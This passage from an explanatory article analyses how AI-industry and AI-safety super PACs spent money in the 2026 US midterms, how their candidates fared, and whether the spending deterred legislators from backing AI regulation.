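Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates it supported (59 percent) won, a rate well below Leading the Future's. The comparison overstates Leading the Future's relative success, because Public First chose fewer and often harder races, and its most expensive one was the losing campaign for Bores.

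Public First's winners matter more to AI policy than the percentage suggests. They include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law and won a swing district there. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. It also spent over $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee of North Carolina defeat a progressive primary challenger. Foushee co-chairs House Democrats' commission on AI. Leading the Future supported many candidates with no particular interest in AI policy.

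Guardrails Alliance was much smaller and opposed two candidates, Flint and Gomez, who both lost. Accounts based on the same TechCrunch article differ on the cost. UA.News reports just over $1 million for both campaigns together, while the Daily Caller News Foundation reports more than $1 million for each.

Flint's defeat proves little, because Republicans lost seats nearly everywhere that year. The national swing against Republicans cannot explain Gomez's defeat, since he lost to a fellow Democrat, Angela Gonzalez-Torres. Guardrails Alliance supported her with another $300,000, but Los Angeles voters could have had plenty of reasons to replace Gomez that had nothing to do with AI.

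The two main networks are also closer on policy than their spending against each other suggests. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Lieu's office republished. They disagree most over whether one federal standard should replace state AI laws.

### Whether the money deters legislators

Critics and supporters of the network both think its money could matter most in races it never entered. Sacha Haworth of The Tech Oversight Project told WIRED that the network had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety". Before the election, Ghosh predicted that the spending would "absolutely" pay off once the new Congress took office.

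Deterrence is difficult to observe because a legislator who drops a bill out of fear has reason to give a different explanation. Most of the visible cases suggest that legislators were not deterred. The White House pressured Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, to drop his AI transparency bill, but he remained publicly defiant on AI safety. He campaigned against AI super PAC money and won election to the state Senate, Axios reported.

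The network also weakened its threat to state legislators who sponsor AI laws. Its filings show no campaign against Wiener or Rutinel, both well-known authors of such laws, and both went to Congress. A third sponsor lost narrowly after an $8.2 million attack.

White thinks much of the crypto super PACs' leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that the 2026 results have greatly reduced that fear. The same reasoning would apply to Leading the Future, which copied Fairshake's design. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. Brad Carson of Public First called the election "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Both men want stricter rules, but the exit polls give their claims some support.

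Candidates who benefited from the network's spending have not reliably supported its positions either. Donalds, who benefited from over $2 million in advertising, won the governorship and came out in favor of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the top beneficiaries at $1.1 million, wants "federal guardrails" for AI. That may be compatible with the national standard the network wants, depending on what the guardrails are.

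Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, responded to critics that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about passing it should build a broad coalition. He is correct, and the 60-vote threshold also means the network may not need many loyal allies. Blocking a bill takes 41 votes, and 44 senators will be outside the Democratic majority. But the federal preemption law that the network wants would also need 60 votes, so the threshold helps the network only in blocking new federal regulation.

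### Plans for 2028

The network intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News. It starts with a little over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns like the one against Bores but much less than the $70 million it had at the beginning of 2026.

Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose candidates the AI industry supports. Carson expects AI safety to be a litmus test in 2028 that forces politicians in both parties to take a critical position on technology.

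Finding new donors may be harder than finding candidates. The Brockmans have withheld their second $25 million, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In mid-October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. He has started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats, whose votes the network will need because they will control both chambers of the next Congress.
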